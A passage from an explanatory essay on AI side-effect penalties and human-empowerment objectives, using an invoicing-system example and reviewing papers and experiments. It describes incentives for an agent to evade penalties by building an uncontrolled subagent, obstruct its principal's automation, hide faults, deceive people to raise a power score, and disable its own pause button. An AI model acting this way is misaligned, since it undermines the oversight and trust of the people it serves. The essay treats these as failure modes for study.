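where *G* is the gap between the starting weight and a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. If *G* is 3 and the step size is 0.3, the average can exceed the target by up to 0.11 after 100 actions, but by only 0.011 after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The guarantee may not hold for lost understanding. It requires that the cautious default do no harm and that someone observe the loss from each action, although a bounded delay in observing it only adds to the temporary excess. A company could bring people into the calculation by having one overseer rate how easily an engineer could maintain the code. But the weight responds only to observed losses, and nobody directly observes what engineers have stopped understanding. An AI judge could estimate this, and random errors in its estimates would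 mostly cancel out over time. But if the judge always overrated the engineers' understanding by 0.1, the true average loss could stay 0.1 above the target.

The guarantee also covers only a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for rare catastrophes. If an outage happens once in five years and nobody can restore service, a good average over thousands of edits won't help.

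### AUP in the invoicing case

The invoicing example shows what AUP rewards. The auxiliary goals are the three later jobs: restoring service, changing a tax rule and exporting the records. The baseline is option N, in which the agent does nothing and has a 0.8 chance of success at each job. To keep the calculation simple, each option counts as one action, and the weight is 10.

| Option | Task reward | Average change in the agent's ability | Penalty | Total |
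|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: repair the code | 6 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 5.67 |
| B: rewrite for agents only | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| C: rewrite with documentation and practice | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 8.0 |

The agent chooses B. It is penalized slightly because the rewrite makes it better at all three jobs, but not for leaving the engineers almost unable to restore service. If only losses counted, as in relative reachability, B would have no penalty.

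The agent won't choose C at any weight. Both rewrites improve the agent's abilities equally, so C always scores one point less than B. Above a weight of 60, the agent prefers A, and above 180 it does nothing. A designer who started with a very high weight and gradually lowered it would reach A first, and the engineers would keep their skills. But this would be luck, because the agent would choose A only because A changes its own abilities least. The same agent could delete the only notes that explain the tax rules and incur almost no penalty, as long as it could still change the rules itself.

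Naiff and Goel call measures like AUP and relative reachability "indexical" because they depend on what this particular agent can do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes the distance these measures calculate as how hard it would be "for the agent" to maximize a reward from one state compared with another. An agent penalized for becoming more capable could therefore avoid the penalty by building a second agent outside its control and letting that one become more capable. In the invoicing case, the agent could set up a separate maintenance program that takes over the engineers' work, while its own abilities hardly change.

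Adding a goal such as "the engineers can restore service" to the list wouldn't fully solve this, because AUP would measure how well the agent could bring that about, perhaps by teaching the engineers for three months. The agent could still do this after B, so the penalty might be small even though the engineers couldn't restore service themselves if there were an outage tomorrow. The penalty would count their loss only if it measured what they can do without help.

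### When people's skills would have changed anyway

Suppose a designer measures the engineers' chance of restoring service unaided, which is 0.8 at the start and 0.1 after B. The choice of baseline is still a problem, partly because other people and agents also affect the engineers' skills.

For example, another supplier's agent may be ready to do the same rewrite. Under the inaction baseline, the engineers' chance would have dropped to 0.1 anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for B. If the other agent uses the same kind of baseline, the engineers lose their skills and neither agent is penalized. If gains count as well, C scores even worse, because it leaves the engineers' chance at 0.7 instead of 0.1. At a weight of 10, the agent is penalized 6 points for protecting them.

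Skills may also fade without a rewrite. If agents already handle most outages, the engineers' chance might drop from 0.8 to 0.3 over two years because they get no practice. Compared with that future, B lowers their chance by only 0.2 instead of 0.7. The stepwise baseline penalizes the fading itself even less. An agent that has handled every outage for a year gets almost no penalty for handling the next one, because leaving a single outage to the engineers would hardly restore their skills.

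The stepwise baseline also gives the agent little reason to finish option C. Documentation and practice sessions are like closing the door in the example from Krakovna and colleagues. The agent incurs a penalty for the engineers' loss when it rewrites the system. Their inability to restore service then becomes the default, so teaching them doesn't reduce the penalty. If gains count, the agent even incurs a penalty for raising their chance of restoring service from 0.1 to 0.7. Lindner and colleagues criticize the simulation behind the stepwise baseline for a related reason. It assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, so a rewrite that the agent intends to document gets the same penalty as one it will abandon.

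Using the starting state as the baseline avoids these excuses, since it penalizes the agent for the whole drop from 0.8. But it also gives the agent a reason to stop people from automating. If the company decides to move its invoicing to an outside service, the engineers will lose their skills and the agent will be penalized. It might exaggerate the risks of the move or never finish exporting the records. This is the sushi problem again, but here the agent is obstructing its own principal, which is probably worse than the loss of skill.

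Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a precise test for this kind of incentive, which sets the task reward to zero so that only the reward for avoiding side effects remains. If the agent could then earn more by departing from the default, it has an incentive to interfere. They proved that their own method, which in effect compares the agent with the inaction baseline, creates no such incentive in worlds without randomness.

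The inaction baseline protects people's freedom to automate only when they would have made the same decision without the agent. If a company outsources its invoicing because the agent's earlier repairs went so well, the decision is partly the agent's effect, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to discourage it. The baseline also doesn't penalize an agent for damage that someone else would have done anyway.

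### Small losses that add up

Almost any edit to a program makes someone's knowledge of it slightly out of date, and any measure of that knowledge will be imprecise. A designer might therefore let the agent ignore small losses. Suppose the tolerance is 0.06 per edit, and the agent makes ten edits that each lower the engineers' chance of restoring service by 0.05. The stepwise baseline for each edit is the system as the previous edit left it, so all ten edits pass. Together, they lower the engineers' chance from 0.8 to 0.3.

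Without a tolerance, the penalty would at least apply to every loss. At a weight of 10, it would be 0.5 points per edit, or 5 points in total. But the agent would still make every edit that earned more than 0.5 points, and the engineers would end up just as badly off.

An adjustable weight can make this worse. If a company used Overman and Bayati's method with a target of 0.06 and counted each edit as a loss of 0.05, the average loss would always be below the target. The weight would fall a little after every edit, making the agent less cautious as the engineers lost control of the system. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits the average loss and not the total.

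The obvious remedy is to compare every edit with the system as it was before the first one. The second edit would then bring the total loss to 0.1, over the tolerance. But if each edit is a separate request to a new agent, each agent will treat the system it finds as the starting state. The company would therefore have to record how well its engineers could run the system when it last tested them, and give that record to every agent.

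Using the record as a penalty would bring back the incentive to stop people from automating. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could instead be a sign that the designer should give feedback. In the invoicing case, the agent would pause before the second edit, tell the manager that it would lower the engineers' chance of restoring service from 0.75 to 0.7, and ask whether to continue. If the agent's reward didn't depend on the answer, it would have less reason to exaggerate or hide the risk.

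## Penalizing the loss of human knowledge

In the invoicing case, attainable utility preservation (AUP) led the agent to choose option B, the rewrite that only agents can maintain, because AUP measures only what the agent can do. A designer could instead measure what people will be able to do once the agent has finished. Researchers mainly at the University of Toronto developed versions of this idea in 2022 and 2023, first for people's abilities and then for their knowledge.

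### Caring about whoever comes next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, had in mind students who share a kitchen. The agent uses the kitchen first, and other people use it after the agent has left. The agent can't control them, but it has some idea of what they are likely to want. It earns its ordinary task reward until the last step, when it receives

*α₁* × *r* + *γ* × *α₂* × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*)

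*r* is the task reward for that step, and *s* is the state the agent leaves the kitchen in. *V* is a value function, which gives the total reward another person can expect to earn from a given state. The agent considers several possible value functions because it doesn't know exactly what others want. *P*(*V*) is the probability it gives to each one, and Σ sums the results. The "caring coefficients" *α₁* and *α₂* set how much the agent's task and other people's prospects count. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

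This approach matters most when other people's abilities differ from the agent's. Alamdari and colleagues compared their considerate agent with one that prepared only for its own future tasks, like the agents of Krakovna and colleagues. In one test, cooking contaminated the kitchen. The agent that prepared for itself cleaned up in one step, but the next cook had an allergy and still couldn't use the kitchen. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that planned for its own return put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook took longer to get it.

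More caring isn't always better. In a test where agents made boxes in a locked factory, an agent with *α₂* set to zero left without returning the only key, so the next agent couldn't make anything. With a slightly higher setting, it returned the key before leaving. With a much higher one, it also carried materials to the factory for the next agent, which took more effort than it saved. Caring a lot about one person can also inconvenience someone else. One agent gave up 50 points to build a fence around another's garden, and a third agent had to walk around it. An agent that cared only about the invoicing engineers might likewise make the system worse for customers.

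One version of the reward, which depends on how many tasks other people could still start, comes close to protecting people's ability to do things without help. In the test, five people might need the key to a mail room, and the agent had to choose where to leave it. With *α₂* at 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At 5, it chose a room that four could enter, and at 25, it left the key in a distant common area that all five could reach.

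The basic formula also rewards improvements, such as preheating the oven for the next cook. To discourage only harm, the designer can cap the value at its starting level by replacing *V*(*s*) with the smaller of *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s₀*), where *s₀* is the starting state. In a test with six agents who all wanted the same doll, the agent without this cap left the doll near most of the others. With the cap, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have left one agent worse off and the others' gains no longer counted.

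This part of the reward applies only when the agent finishes, so the agent may have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen under certain conditions, including that every step lowers the agent's reward. But an agent that maintains software may have no last step, so its designer would have to check on the engineers at intervals instead.

### When a known method stops working

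*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of harm an agent's plan can do to other people. A plan has a "goal side effect" if someone could have reached a goal before the agent acted but can't afterward. It has a "policy side effect" if the method someone knows for reaching a goal no longer works, even if another method would.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it chooses them well, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to find a new path.

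Option B would have a policy side effect on the invoicing engineers. The procedure they know for restoring service would stop working, although they could eventually learn a new one.

Klassen and colleagues wrote a program that finds plans with as few of these effects as possible, and compared it with one that changed as little as possible. In the truck example, changing as little as possible reduced the number of unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. Protecting the goals directly left only one blocked. Planning this way took 38 seconds instead of half a second, because the planner had to work out what each animal could do afterward. The method covers only what others could do immediately after the agent finishes, not a series of goals they might pursue over the following years.

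### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended the idea from what people can do to what they know. They define an epistemic side effect as a change in what people or other agents know or believe that the agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify. It can take three forms.

An agent creates a false belief if it says something untrue, does something that others misinterpret, or secretly changes something so that a true belief becomes false. For example, someone who secretly eats the last of the cake leaves a housemate expecting cake after dinner. Similarly, an agent might move a discount rule in the invoicing system to another file while the engineers keep editing the old file.

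An agent causes ignorance if people no longer know something they used to know. Klassen and colleagues give the example of an agent changing someone's password, so that the person can't get into their account. Option B mostly causes this kind of harm. The engineers know that the system is new and that they don't understand it.

A true belief can also do harm if it is only part of the truth. If a virtual assistant correctly tells its user that a shopping mall is open but doesn't mention that a disease is spreading there, the user may go and catch it. An agent might correctly report that its code passed every test, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the tests covered the tax rules.

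To account for these effects, Klassen and colleagues replaced *V*(*s*) in the earlier formula with *V*(*h*, *s*), called a history-state value function. The history *h* is everything the person has observed and done so far. The function includes both *h* and *s* because people act on what they have seen, but the results depend on the actual state. If the engineers haven't seen any of a rewrite of the code, they will follow the old restart procedure, and it will fail. If the agent has run practice sessions with them, *h* is different and they will do better with the same code. An ordinary value function can't represent this difference, because it assumes that people know the actual state of the world.

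The last reward is therefore

*α₁* × *r* + *γ* × *α₂* × E[*V*(*h*, *s*)]

where E means the average over the value functions the person might have, weighted by their probabilities. To remove credit for improvements, the designer replaces the average with the smaller of E[*V*(*h*, *s*)] and E[*V*(⟨⟩, *s₀*)]. The empty brackets stand for a person who hasn't observed anything yet, so the agent earns at most what it would for leaving people as well off as they were at the start.

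### The kitchen experiment

Klassen and colleagues tested the reward in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, cooks a meal, puts everything away and leaves. A person then comes in to do their own task. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The robot and the person each lose one point per action, and *α₂* was 4.01, so the robot would take up to four extra steps to save the person one.

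They compared three robots. One considered only its own task, another also considered the person but assumed the person could see everything, and the third used the new reward. The table shows how many points the person lost because of the robot's actions.

| Scenario | Robot considers only its task | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
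| A: person wants dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: person wants utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: person wants dishes but checks only one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first two scenarios, the robot that considered only its task put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything used the cupboard on the right, which would have been most convenient for someone who knew the objects were there. The third robot took four extra steps to return everything to where the person expected it. So the right place for an object depends partly on where people think it is. This is also a reason for an agent to keep a program's existing structure when a new one would be only slightly better.

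Scenario C shows that the same mistake can be much worse for someone who is less persistent. The robot didn't know that this person would check only one cupboard, but it protected them anyway by putting things back.

In scenario D, a robot taking the quickest route knocks over a sign that warns of a wet floor. The person can't see that the floor is wet, so without the sign they slip and lose ten points. The third robot took two extra steps to go around the sign. The robot that assumed the person could see everything had no reason to avoid the sign, since such a person wouldn't need it. Comments in code can work like this sign. An engineer who has never seen an odd tax rule needs the comment that explains it, though agents may not.

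In Scenario E, if the robot leaves a cupboard open, the person sees food inside, can't tell that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. The third robot closes the cupboard, which protects the person by keeping them ignorant of the food. An agent with the same reward might hide a fault from engineers because it expected them to make the fault worse. That would conflict with corrigibility, and the reward has no term for honesty, so designers would need a separate rule for it.

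The experiment shows that the formula can work in very favorable conditions. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and calculated their value functions in advance. The robot could see the whole kitchen, every action had a predictable result, and the person acted only after the robot had left. The method also doesn't explicitly model what the person believes. It accounts for beliefs only through the person's actions, so it can't penalize the robot for a false belief that doesn't make those actions less effective.

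Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, addressed that last limitation with a planner that represents beliefs directly. A designer can set it to favor plans that leave people with true beliefs. In one puzzle about sharing secrets among four agents, the planner's plan took 4 steps when it only had to reach the goal. With added preferences for giving everyone true beliefs, the plan took 11 steps and satisfied 15 of the 16 preferences that could be satisfied together. When set to favor false beliefs instead, the planner found plans that spread them. It judges truth by the planning agent's own beliefs, so if the agent is wrong about the tax rules, a planner set to favor true beliefs will favor plans that give the engineers the same wrong beliefs.

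### The engineers' ability in the invoicing case

A similar penalty changes the agent's choice in the invoicing case. For each of the three later jobs, the designer calculates how much an option lowers the engineers' unaided chance of success compared with the agent doing nothing. The designer counts any gain as zero and averages the three results. Option B lowers the engineers' chances by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.5. Option C, the rewrite with documentation and practice, lowers them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.067. The penalty's weight is 10, as in the AUP calculation.

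| Option | Task reward | Average loss in engineers' ability | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: repair the code | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B: rewrite for agents only | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: rewrite with documentation and practice | 9 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 8.33 |

The agent now chooses C, which it wouldn't do under AUP at any weight. C scores one point less than B before the penalty but loses 0.433 less ability, so it beats B if the weight is above 1/0.433, or about 2.3. It beats A if the penalty on C is less than 3 points, which means a weight below 45. Any weight between these limits works, so the designer doesn't need to set it precisely.

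The ability estimates don't have to be precise either. At a weight of 10, the agent prefers C to B as long as it estimates B's loss at more than 0.167, a third of the true figure. But an agent that made its own estimates could score higher by underestimating the loss, so the estimates should come from another source.

How the designer combines the losses also matters. The calculation above applies the cap to each job separately, as Alamdari and colleagues did. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith applied it to the overall average, which allows gains to cancel losses. An agent could then make the engineers worse at restoring service if it made them better at changing a tax rule by the same amount. Averaging over engineers would also mislead. If one of the three can restore service with a chance of 0.7 and the others can't do it, their average is 0.23, but the company has a 0.7 chance as long as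 that engineer is available.

### Where the numbers would come from

The abilities in the example are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them. Klassen and colleagues suggest inferring people's value functions from their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But watching engineers work with an agent shows little about how they would manage without it. The company would have to test them without the agent, and those tests would measure only their current ability. To choose between B and C, the agent has to predict their ability after each rewrite.

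Driving lessons offer a partial model. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a driving assistant that takes into account both how well the student drives now and how much they are likely to learn. It estimates how much a student could learn in a situation from how much better students do there with help than without it. If help makes little difference, the situation is probably too easy or too hard. The assistant steers toward situations where help makes a large difference, and helps less in them. To estimate this difference for parallel parking, the researchers had 17 novices park from eight starting spots, sometimes with help and sometimes alone.

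Sixty people took part in a driving-simulator test of the assistant, half in racing and half in parking. In racing, people who practiced with it improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people who practiced with an ordinary assistant. People who practiced alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as people who used the new assistant. In parking, the clearest gains came when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. The practice and the unaided tests took place in one session of about an hour, so the results don't show whether the skill lasted.

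Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to AI-assisted coding. An agent might leave engineers the repairs they could almost do alone and handle the rest. But a novice can park a simulated car many times in an hour, and the next student faces the same task. A company rewrites its invoicing system perhaps once in several years, and each rewrite requires different knowledge. The agent would have to use data from other systems and other engineers to predict which repairs an engineer could almost do alone, and those predictions would probably be less accurate.

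### Language models that track beliefs

An agent might also estimate what engineers know from what they have seen. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith suggested in 2023 that designers could ask a language model what people would believe in a given situation, and researchers have since built systems that do parts of this. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a model to judge whether a statement about a person's current belief is likely, given their previous belief and what they have just observed. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are and compares this with the objects' actual locations. A language model then selects the mistakes that matter for what the person is doing, and the robot tells the person about them. In the kitchen experiment, such a robot could have left the dishes in the other cupboard and told the person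 it had done so.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *MindPower* (2025) found that models reasoned well about stated beliefs but less well about beliefs they had to infer from what they saw. People did better than any of the models at correcting false beliefs. The invoicing agent would face the harder task, because engineers rarely list what they believe about a program. It would have to infer their beliefs from the files they opened and the changes they reviewed, and someone may approve a change without reading it.

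Models can also confuse what a person believes with what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. When the user said "I vaguely remember", the models were up to 50 percentage points more accurate if the belief was true than if it was false. With "I seriously doubt", they were up to 14 points more accurate on false information. Models that checked the facts while reasoning did worse on false beliefs, although adding one instruction could reverse the failure. If an engineer says she thinks the discount comes before tax, and the rewrite has reversed the order, the agent should correct her, but it also has to record what she believed, because her colleagues may believe it too.

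Tools for programmers mostly model simpler things than how well a person understands a system. *TOM-SWE* (2025) adds a separate user model to a coding agent to track what the user wants and how they like to work. In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that adapts its explanations of code to a developer's experience, role and preferred style. The developer enters these once in a questionnaire, so the assistant has no record of which parts of the program they understand. In a test with 18 people, those using the assistant finished 26% faster than those working without AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The two groups' descriptions of the code were about equally accurate.

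*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using a language model to suggest what a person believes and a separate record to store the evidence and how uncertain it is. For the invoicing system, the record might show that one engineer practiced a restart in March and that nobody has opened the new tax module. The engineers could check and correct this record, which they couldn't do with a single number from a model.

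Penalties for harming others can already influence agents built on language models, at least when the harm is easy to detect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied coding agents that do favors for one another, some of which can break an absent team's work. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer of the favors requested, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Feedback about the downstream errors they had caused seemed to help the agents find safer ways to do the favors. In the invoicing case, the equivalent would be telling the agent how the engineers did in their last practice session. But a gap in the engineers' knowledge may not show until an outage, whereas broken code can fail a test within minutes.

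### Knowledge held in reserve

Even with accurate estimates, a penalty based on what people can expect to achieve may undervalue knowledge they rarely use. The invoicing calculation avoided this by counting all three jobs equally and assuming the engineers would do them alone. If the designer instead asked how well the engineers would do with an agent's help, their chance of restoring service would be 0.9 after either rewrite, up from 0.8. The penalty on both rewrites would be zero, and the agent would choose B whatever the penalty's weight.

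The designer could instead weight each job by how likely the engineers are to face it alone. Suppose the scores cover one year, the engineers have a 1% chance of having to restore service without an agent, and the other two jobs can always wait for one. The expected loss is then 0.007 for B and 0.001 for C, and the agent would prefer C only if the penalty's weight were above about 167. If a failed recovery is as bad as losing 100 points, the earlier break-even chance of 1 in 60 applies, so B is the better choice at 1% and C at 5%. But even at 5% a year, a company would have about a 77% chance of going five years without such an outage, so it couldn't reliably tell from its records whether the chance was 1% or 5%. An agent that learned the probability from those five years might set it close to zero.

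Some knowledge also isn't specific to one task. An engineer who understands the discount rules may notice that an instruction from the sales department makes no sense, but "noticing wrong instructions" is unlikely to be on a list of future tasks. The penalty wouldn't cover the loss of this ability unless someone thought to add it to the list.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* offers a way to weight goals by their importance instead of by how likely anyone is to pursue them, so the agent can protect people's freedom to do things nobody expects. The company could give recovery without an agent a high weight even if it had never been necessary. Someone would still have to choose the list of goals and their weights, and revise them as the system changed.

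Penalizing every loss of knowledge directly would avoid the need for a list, but it would also penalize harmless losses. Any rewrite makes much of what the engineers know about the old code out of date, so C would incur a large penalty too, even though the engineers could still run the system. Klassen and colleagues note that keeping people's beliefs stable while the world changes may be undesirable. The engineers need to learn how the new system works, and they can safely forget the restart procedure for a program the company no longer uses.

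## Rewarding the agent for people's power to act

Penalizing an agent for reducing people's abilities gives it no reason to improve them, so a designer could instead reward the agent for what people are able to do. The invoicing agent would then run practice sessions because they make the engineers more capable, even if it hadn't reduced their abilities. Researchers have proposed scoring people's power either by how much their choices affect the world or by how many goals they could reach.

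### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with a person's actions going in at one end and later states of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

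*empowerment* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the person's next *n* actions, *S* is the state of the world after them, and *p*(*a*) is how often the person would choose each sequence of actions. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about *S*. The "max" means the formula uses the *p*(*a*) that would give the person the most influence.

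Suppose an engineer has four buttons that each set a different tax rule. If she presses them equally often, an observer who can't see the buttons faces four equally likely outcomes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons set the same rule, her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if every button picks a rule at random, because her choice then doesn't affect the result.

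Empowerment is attractive as a goal for an assistant because the designer doesn't have to know what the engineer wants. But it also doesn't measure whether she knows what each action does. If someone peels the labels off her four buttons, her empowerment is still 2 bits, although she now gets the rule she wants only one time in four. Option B, the rewrite that only agents can maintain, has a similar effect. The engineers can still change what the system does by editing any line of the code, but they can't tell which edit does what.

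Empowerment also counts influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals, seven useless switches and three time steps. If the assistant connects the person's controls to the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the assistant connects the controls to the goals, the person can reach any of them for certain, but only 13 histories are possible, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person never reaches a goal. An agent could similarly score well by adding hundreds of display settings to the invoicing system while taking away control of the tax rules.

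This example is deliberately extreme. In 1,000 random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and a score based on reachable goals ranked situations fairly similarly. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. But the person might want any outcome in those environments, so useless switches could not occur.

### Counting the goals people can reach

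Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. Their agent doesn't try to guess which goal a person has. It works with a long list of goals that people might have, and calculates power in five steps:

1. For each goal, estimate the chance *C* that the person would reach it if they tried. This takes into account the person's knowledge and mistakes, what other people will do and what the agent will do.
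2. Add up the squares of these chances. Call the sum *X*.
3. Take the logarithm, log₂ *X*, as the person's power in bits.
4. Combine everyone's power at that moment into one score.
5. Add up the scores over time, with later moments counting slightly less.

With four labeled buttons, the engineer can reach any of four goals with certainty, so *X* is 4 and her power is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. Without labels, her chance of reaching each goal is 1/4, so *X* is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and her power is −2 bits. A negative number means she has less control than someone who is sure to reach a single goal.

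Squaring the chances makes reliable control count for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The score in step 4 favors equality between people. In its simplest form, it gives the agent a penalty of 1/*X* for each person. If two people can each reach four goals for certain, the penalty is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one can reach eight and the other two, the total number of bits is the same, but the penalty rises to 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. If each can reach only two, the penalty is 1. Leaving one person with only one reachable goal would then raise the penalty above 1 however much power the other person gained, so the agent won't do this.

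Adding up the scores over time favors reversible changes, because an irreversible change removes options at every later moment. This also gives the agent a reason to check an order before carrying it out. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, an agent that obeys immediately does the right thing 90% of the time. An agent that asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, is right about 99% of the time. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) calculate that the agent should ask a fairly patient person for confirmation exactly once, because asking again takes time and adds little accuracy.

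In this newer paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach shouldn't change the person's power, and a person's power in two unrelated areas should add up to their total power across both. But these requirements don't determine which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. If a designer listed "export the records" 50 times, once for each file format, the engineers would seem powerful after option B, although they would have little chance of restoring service themselves.

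A 2025 experiment used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to be helpful without knowing what the person wants, at least on a small grid. But the simulated person had no skills to lose, and the robot was always present.

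### What a power-maximizing agent might do

Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to label its buttons and commit to what each one does, since people can reach more goals if they know how the agent will respond. They expect it to offer a limited number of options, because people choose badly from very long menus. They also think it would teach people useful skills, though they describe this as an intuition and haven't tested it.

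Other predictions are more worrying. In one example, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot gives those to the person, keeps the others because the person couldn't use them, and moves on to the next box. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains more. An agent that improves software could do the same by giving people a few useful features and filling the rest of the program with controls that only agents understand.

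The agent might also deceive people for their own good. Suppose two people must each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to refuse is better off cooperating. The agent can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other will refuse, and it then earns a higher score for human power than if they had known the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about what others will do.

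The agent might disable its own pause button. A working button gives the person one more thing to control, but pausing the agent takes away its help. In a calculation from the 2026 paper, the person's power is 100 while the agent runs and 90 while it is paused, on a scale that counts reachable goals. The agent keeps the button working only if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. If the person's power without the agent were only 50, this limit would fall to about 1 in 100. So the more people rely on the agent, the more reason it has to prevent them from pausing it. In most cases, it would also disable a button that destroyed it, because the loss of its help would be permanent.

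Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that disabling the pause button is undesirable, because the agent does so only when this increases human power as their score measures it. But people need a pause button most when the score is wrong or the agent has miscalculated it. An agent that disables the button whenever it considers itself useful enough fails the most basic condition of corrigibility.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

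Ellis and colleagues trained a real assistant on a simplified version of empowerment. It works like autocomplete, suggesting the next piece of code for the programmer to accept or reject. Such assistants often guess too far ahead, so the programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The researchers' method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make:

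1. Take a program that someone has already written and pick a random point in it.
2. Ask a language model how likely the code after that point is, given only the code before it.
3. Find the longest stretch of that code whose likelihood is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write this stretch and then stop.

Step 3 chooses the length

*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ *π*(next *i* tokens | code so far) < *η*

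A token is a word or part of a word, *π* is the probability from the language model, and the likelihood threshold is 2 to the power −*η*. Suppose the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The likelihood of the first four together is 0.83, and that of all five is 0.33. If *η* is 0.32, the threshold is about 0.8, so the assistant learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

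Typing something predictable does little to empower a programmer, because it has little influence on how the program turns out. If the assistant types it instead, the programmer's next action is more likely to matter. But this is a rough approximation, because a token's influence can't be greater than the uncertainty about it, so the method estimates only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name, for instance, may be hard to predict and still have no effect on what the program does.

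The method doesn't require anyone to rate suggestions. Its training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer worked on 554 competition problems, with up to 50 turns per problem and up to 10 tokens per turn. It solved problems 192% more often on average with Empower assistants than with a baseline fine-tuned on the same programs without regard to what was predictable.

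They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
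| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the untrained model, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower, compared with 21 from the untrained model, yet people still preferred Empower. They also found Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but with 18 people that difference could be chance.

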